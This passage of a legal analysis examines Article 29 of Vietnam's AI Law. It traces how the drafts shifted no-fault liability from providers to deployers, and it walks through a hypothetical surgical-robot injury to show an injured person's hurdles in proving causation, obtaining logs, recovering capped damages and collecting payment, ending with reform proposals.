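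The enacted law kept the stricter approach but applied it only to deployers, and it dropped the reference to extreme danger. For example, a high-risk system might harm a patient even though the hospital, the seller and the developer all followed the rules. Under the October draft, the hospital and seller could have defeated the patient's no-fault claim by proving that they had followed the rules. Under the November draft, the patient could have claimed from either of them without proving fault. Under Article 29 of the enacted law, the patient can make a no-fault claim only against the hospital, as the deployer.

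Deployers can therefore no longer avoid liability by proving compliance, and they have lost the October drafts' right to recover from others without a contract. Providers benefited, which is hard to justify if the error arose in training or design. Removing the compliance defence does spare the injured person a likely dispute over the quality of a company's risk management files.

The legislature dropped the extreme-danger label but kept the exemptions and the rule on unlawful use that go with it. The October compensation articles had not covered hacking. The drafters may have preferred to copy the rules they wanted, since a general reference to Article 601 would also have raised questions about who "owns" or "possesses" an AI system.

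They also redefined the roles. In October, a provider meant someone who developed a system, or had one developed, and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Version 2.0 separately defined importers and distributors. An English copy of a draft submitted for the National Assembly's approval, published by ComplianceHub (2025), already defined the developer as the enacted law does. The enacted law no longer requires a provider to have developed the system or had it developed, so more companies may count as providers, but being a provider no longer brings direct no-fault liability.

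### Powers left to the Government

The October drafts would have left the Government to set out in a later decree the criteria for judging fault and control, the division of liability among the parties, and the rules for disclosing technical information. The decree could have specified, for instance, how much responsibility a hospital takes on by fine-tuning a model it bought.

Article 29 directs the Government to regulate only administrative sanctions. The Government can still influence compensation indirectly, because it sets the detailed rules on risk classification and on the duties in Article 14, including the encouragement to insure. But the AI Law gives it no comparable mandate to divide compensation between a provider and a deployer or to create a presumption of causation. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026) notes that the Government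 has yet to clarify many vague points in the law. The courts are more likely than the Government to clarify most questions about compensation.

### Why did the rules change?

No recorded reason is known for removing providers from the no-fault rule. The Government of Vietnam's *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), its formal submission of the bill, cannot explain the decision because it dates from 7 November, and two weeks later the minister was still presenting a draft that made providers liable. The submission may explain why the compliance defence was dropped earlier, but VietNamNet's reports of the minister's presentation give no reason for that either.

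According to Pháp luật và Phát triển, the National Assembly's Committee for Science, Technology and Environment warned that AI can replicate or amplify human errors, and that unclear liability rules could lead to disputes among providers, deployers, integrators and users, especially over cross-border services. It asked for principles to allocate responsibility and to distinguish intentional faults, unintentional faults and unforeseeable technical limitations, so that the law would be fair and still encourage innovation. VietNamNet's *NA Standing Committee debates draft law on artificial intelligence* reported that the committee also wanted the draft checked further against the Civil Code and the law on product quality.

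Article 29 reflects only part of this advice. Naming a single payer may prevent some disputes about whom to sue, and relying on the Civil Code for other claims reduces the risk of conflict between the two laws. But the article has no separate rule for unforeseeable technical errors. Foreign providers also have less direct liability than under the November draft, although the committee wanted the law to clarify their responsibilities.

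Deputies also called for clearer definitions and consistency with international norms, according to Viet Nam News' *National Assembly sets legal framework to guide responsible AI growth*. The day before the vote, Nam Anh's *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (2025) listed the AI fund, the national AI committee and the protection of vulnerable groups among the issues that deputies wanted clarified.

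Businesses could comment at a workshop on 15 October, which the business federation VCCI (2025) organised with the committee and the ministry. In *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, dated the same day, Trần (2025) described uncertainty about how to determine responsibility for AI output. Trần directs LuatVietnam, which runs an AI legal assistant. The proposals that followed concerned checks before market release, labelling, intellectual property and the citation of sources, and did not address the compensation articles. AI companies had an interest in removing compulsory insurance and joint liability, but this does not show that they asked for it.

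A general wish for a shorter law that was easier on AI companies may explain part of the change. The minister described the bill as a way to manage risks while promoting AI development, and the law lost about a third of its articles between October and December. This explanation is a guess, and it accounts for the lighter burden on providers better than the heavier one on the hospitals and banks that use their systems.

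## Can an injured person prove the claim and collect the money?

Article 29 of the AI Law lets some injured people claim compensation without proving fault, but they must still prove that an AI system caused their damage. The company they sue usually holds the records they could use to prove this. Even a claimant who wins may collect little, because the AI Law does not require anyone to carry insurance.

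Suppose an AI-controlled surgical robot damages a nerve in a patient's arm. A local company sold the robot, and a foreign company trained its AI. The robot meets the conditions of its entry on the high-risk list, and everyone followed the rules. The hospital, as deployer, therefore owes the patient no-fault compensation under clause 2 if the patient can prove the claim.

### Proving that the AI caused the damage

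*Civil procedure Code 2015, Code No. 92/2015/QH13 on civil procedure* (2015), in LuatVietnam's translation, requires claimants to collect their own evidence and give it to the court. If they produce too little, the court decides on the evidence in the file. This general rule also applies to AI claims because the legislature dropped the presumption of causation that was in the draft.

The patient has to show that the hospital used a high-risk system, that the nerve is damaged and that the robot damaged it. Hospital records should be enough to prove the first two points. The third is harder, mainly because an operation can injure a nerve even when nobody makes a mistake, and the patient has to rule that out. Separating the robot's errors from the surgeon's matters less, because the hospital is also liable for its employees' wrongful acts.

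A missed diagnosis is harder to prove. The patient must show that the tumour was visible on the scan and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. The Supreme People's Court requires damage to be the inevitable result of the act. If earlier treatment saves only four in ten such patients, a court may doubt that missing the tumour caused a particular patient's death. A rejected loan applicant must similarly show that a correct credit score would have led to a loan.

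When a consumer sues a trader or service provider, Article 91 of the Civil Procedure Code requires the business to prove that it was not at fault. This exception could matter for systems outside clause 2, because a patient who counts as the hospital's consumer would have an easier case even if the court thinks that liability requires fault. The exception does not cover causation, and a hospital that followed every instruction might well prove that it was not at fault.

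### Getting the logs

The robot's logs could show which software version was running, what movements the AI commanded and whether the surgeon overrode them. Under Article 106 of the Civil Procedure Code, the patient first asks the hospital or seller for these records in writing. It then has 15 days to supply them or explain in writing why it will not. A patient who has tried everything necessary and still can't get the records can ask the court to order their release. That request must identify the documents, who holds them and what they are meant to prove, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what a surgical robot records.

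The company then has another 15 days to comply. Refusing without good reason can lead to an administrative penalty or prosecution, and the company must still hand over the records. The October drafts of the AI Law would have allowed the court to count a refusal against the company, but the Code's rules on evidence do not require this. The court decides on the evidence it has, so a missing log may hurt the patient's case more than the hospital's.

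Speed matters because companies may overwrite logs or update software. Article 110 lets a party ask the court to seal, copy or otherwise preserve evidence that is in danger of destruction. In an emergency, the patient can request protective measures when filing the lawsuit. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 also requires providers and deployers to preserve relevant logs and data after a serious incident, whatever the system's risk level. They must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise. These duties help more with a surgical injury, which doctors may notice at once, than with a missed tumour, if nobody learns of the software's error until a year later.

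The patient will probably need an expert to interpret the logs. Until the court decides to send the case to trial, either side can ask it to appoint an expert, and can commission its own if the court refuses. The expert might run the original scan through the same version of the diagnostic software, or compare the robot's recorded movements with the surgical plan. If the seller has since replaced that version of the software, the patient should ask for a preserved copy as well as the logs.

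### Trade secrets and inspectors

Companies may respond that the AI Law protects their technology. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to explain to the authorities what a system is for and, in general terms, how it works, and to give users and affected people basic public information. These duties do not cover source code, detailed algorithms, parameter sets or trade secrets. Inspectors can demand more under Article 28(3), which requires companies to give them technical files, system logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of an incident or to "allocate liabilities", in the National Assembly of Viet Nam translation.

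Article 14 limits what companies must disclose under the AI Law and does not mention court orders. It probably leaves the court's powers under the Civil Procedure Code intact, although a company could argue that Article 14's protection of trade secrets applies generally. Under Article 109 of that Code, the court keeps business secrets confidential at a party's legitimate request but tells the parties which documents it is withholding. This protects the company, but the patient's expert cannot examine the withheld documents in order to challenge them.

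An inspection may therefore be the patient's best source of technical evidence. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically or when they see signs of a violation. Article 10 also lets them inspect low-risk systems after an incident or complaint, so a patient harmed by ordinary diagnostic software could complain to the authorities before suing. Article 28(4) makes inspection conclusions and penalty decisions public, as far as other laws allow.

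Under Article 92 of the Civil Procedure Code, parties do not have to prove facts confirmed in a legally effective decision of a competent state agency. If the authorities fine the hospital for failing to monitor its robot, the patient can rely on that decision to establish the failure. An inspection conclusion without a penalty is less certain to count as a "decision", but a court could still consider it as evidence.

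An inspectors' decision that the hospital broke a monitoring rule does not establish that the breach injured the patient. On the literal reading of clause 2, the decision could even defeat the patient's no-fault claim, because it would be evidence that the hospital did not comply. If everyone did comply, the inspectors have no violation to punish and may never issue a decision. Article 31 also requires officials to keep confidential the files, training data and source code they receive, so the patient would probably need a court order to obtain them from the agency.

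### What losses can the patient recover?

The AI Law has no rules of its own for calculating compensation. Clause 1 of Article 29 refers to civil law, and courts will presumably use the same rules for clause 2. LuatVietnam's *Civil Code 2015, Law No. 91/2015/QH13* (2015) sets out the recoverable losses in Articles 589 to 592. The parties can agree on any sum for mental suffering, but if they do not agree, the Code caps it at a multiple of the state base salary. That salary rose to 2.53 million dong a month on 1 July 2026, according to VGP's *Base salary shall increase to VND2,53 million from July, 2026* (2026).

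| Harm | Main recoverable losses | Most the court can award for mental suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Lost or damaged property; lost use or income from it; cost of limiting and repairing the damage | No award provided |
| Health | Treatment and rehabilitation; lost income; carer's costs and lost income | 50 base salaries: 126.5 million dong |
| Death | Losses from the injury before death; funeral; support for dependants | 100 base salaries: 253 million dong |
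| Honour, dignity or reputation | Cost of limiting and repairing the damage; lost income | 10 base salaries: 25.3 million dong |

Suppose the patient with the damaged nerve pays 150 million dong for treatment and rehabilitation and loses 15 million a month during six months off work. The patient's spouse takes two months of unpaid leave to provide care, losing 10 million a month. These losses total 150 + 90 + 20 = 260 million dong. If the court also awards the maximum for mental suffering, which is 50 times the monthly basic salary of 2.53 million, or 126.5 million, the total is 386.5 million. That is about $14,500 at the exchange rate implied by Viet Nam News' *Basic salary to rise to $95 per month from July* (2026).

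The ceiling applies only to mental suffering, so a patient who needs years of care can receive far more. Someone who can never work again receives compensation until death, unless the parties agree otherwise. If the patient dies, a dependent child generally receives support until the age of 18. The patient receives no compensation for damage that reasonable precautions would have avoided, such as further loss of movement because they skipped prescribed physiotherapy.

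Reputation claims are often worth much less. If a bank's software wrongly labels a customer as a defaulter, the customer can recover lost income and the cost of correcting the record, but at most 25.3 million dong (about $950) for the distress. An expert examination of the software could easily cost more than that, so many people in this position would have no financial reason to sue, even with a strong case.

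Article 588 of the Civil Code gives the injured person three years to sue from when they know, or should know, that someone has infringed their rights. A patient who learns in March 2027 that a 2026 scan showed a tumour would normally have until March 2030. The start date is less clear if the patient knew that the diagnosis was late but learned only afterwards that AI had read the scan. The Code refers to knowledge of the infringement, not of its technical cause, so the period may run from the earlier date.

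### Collecting from the hospital

A badly injured patient may need money long before the judgment. Under Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Code, the court can order a defendant to pay part of the compensation for death or injury in advance, and can freeze the defendant's assets. But a claimant who wrongly obtains such an order must compensate the defendant for the resulting loss.

Once a patient wins in court, collecting the money depends largely on the hospital's finances. Article 14(5) of the AI Law only encourages providers and deployers to take out liability insurance or make other arrangements to pay for damage. A large hospital can probably pay 386.5 million dong from its own funds, but a small clinic might not be able to pay for a patient's lifelong care.

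The AI Law makes the clinic liable even without fault, but the clinic could also ask for a reduction under Article 585 of the Civil Code, which is available to defendants who were not at fault and cannot afford the full sum. A deployer that complied with every rule can often show that it was not at fault. Article 29 does not exclude this reduction, so part of the loss could fall on the patient if there is no insurance.

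### Collecting from a foreign company

If the foreign developer is liable, for example because it ignored a known defect, Vietnamese law will usually govern the patient's claim. Article 687 of the Civil Code applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, unless the parties choose another law or are both based in the same country. But this does not make it easy to sue the company or obtain its records.

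Article 14(6) of the AI Law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact point in Vietnam. Those whose systems need mandatory certification must have a commercial presence or authorised representative. The law does not make the contact point or representative liable for compensation, or state that either can accept court documents for the company. A commercial presence is more useful to an injured person if it has assets that a court can freeze. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, Decree 142 does not clarify how the requirement applies to services supplied from abroad.

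These duties apply to providers but not developers, so the company that trained the robot's AI may have no contact in Vietnam if another company sells the robot under its own brand. The duties also do not cover foreign providers of medium- and low-risk systems, which include most chatbots and, at present, software that only helps doctors read scans.

The court must go through the competent Vietnamese or foreign authorities to obtain evidence abroad. LuatVietnam's *Law on Mutual Legal Assistance in Civil Matters 2025, No. 102/2025/QH15* (2025) covers requests between Vietnam and other countries, including requests to serve documents and collect evidence. If no reply comes, the court must decide on the evidence it already has under the Civil Procedure Code. A patient who can choose between defendants will usually do better suing the hospital or the local seller.

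### Systems in regulatory testing

An injured person may have fewer rights if the system was in a regulatory sandbox, an officially approved trial under relaxed rules. Article 21 of the AI Law lets the authorities reduce or waive a company's compliance duties based on trial results. Under Decree 142, Articles 22 and 23 of the Law on Science, Technology and Innovation determine when participants are exempt from civil, criminal or administrative liability, according to Trần Anh Tú, a deputy director at the Ministry of Science and Technology quoted in Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026).

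The exemption for participants is limited. The certificate for each trial sets its location, duration, scale and safety conditions, which participants must follow. A hospital approved to test a robot on 20 patients in Hanoi probably could not rely on the exemption after using the robot on a patient in Da Nang.

The patient cannot base a clause 1 claim on a duty that the authorities have waived, just as they cannot base one on a duty postponed by the grace period. The no-fault rule in clause 2 should still apply to a high-risk system unless the science law also exempts the hospital from paying compensation.

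### Proposals for reform

Decree 142 and Decision 33, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists as the instruments that follow the AI Law, do little to fill the law's gaps on proof and payment. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the decree mainly covers classification, safety duties, transparency, incident reports and testing.

*Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm* (*Access to Justice in Eastern Europe*, July 2026) offers the most detailed reform proposal. Its "hybrid" model would keep fault-based liability for low-risk AI. For high-risk AI, it would impose strict liability or a presumption of fault that the defendant can rebut. Makers would be liable for defects in software, including bad training data, faulty updates and security holes. Operators would have stronger duties to assess risks, monitor systems and keep people in control. Courts could order companies to disclose technical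 information, with safeguards for trade secrets.

The paper does not discuss Article 29, although the AI Law had been in force for more than a month when the journal received the manuscript. Some of the paper's proposals, including strict liability for high-risk AI and court-ordered disclosure, therefore overlap with existing law. But its definition of an operator is broader than the AI Law's definition of a deployer. It covers any organisation that benefits from a system and has real control over it, for example by changing its settings or monitoring its results. A seller that remotely updates the surgical robot could also be an operator, which would give the patient a second company to sue.

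Treating software as a product could also remove the doubts about how the Civil Code's rule on poor-quality goods applies to AI. Clear rules would help most when the error arose in training and the hospital could not have detected it.

The article suggests that if a company broke a safety standard, the court could presume the breach contributed to the harm. This resembles the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the article treats as still pending even though the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The withdrawal weakens the argument that Vietnam would be following an EU trend, but causation is still hard to prove. A more serious objection is that the presumption requires a violation, so it would not help the patient in the surgical robot example, where everyone complied. A presumption that applies when a company fails to keep or produce logs would suit that case better.

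In *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence*, Nong Duc Tai of the People's Security Academy proposes considering compulsory insurance or compensation funds for high-risk systems in the longer term, along with special procedures for investigating AI incidents and assessing the damage. Nong also wants developers and deployers to explain AI-assisted decisions that significantly affect people. An official investigation would spare the patient much of the cost of finding out what the robot did, and insurance or a fund would make it more likely that someone could pay.

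The main counterargument is cost. *Civil Tort Liability for AI-Induced Harm* itself warns that strict liability could overburden small and medium-sized Vietnamese firms that lack the resources to manage complex legal risks. A start-up would have to pay for insurance even if its product never hurt anyone, and might leave the market to larger foreign competitors. Article 25 of the AI Law helps small firms with the cost of conformity assessments and gives them free templates, self-assessment tools and training, but it does not mention insurance premiums or compensation.

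This objection is strongest against strict product liability for all software, which would apply to even the smallest developer. It is weaker against compulsory insurance limited to listed high-risk systems, since most AI products are not on the list. It is weakest against a duty to hand over logs that the company already has to keep. If a small clinic is left uninsured, the patient bears any accident costs the clinic cannot pay.
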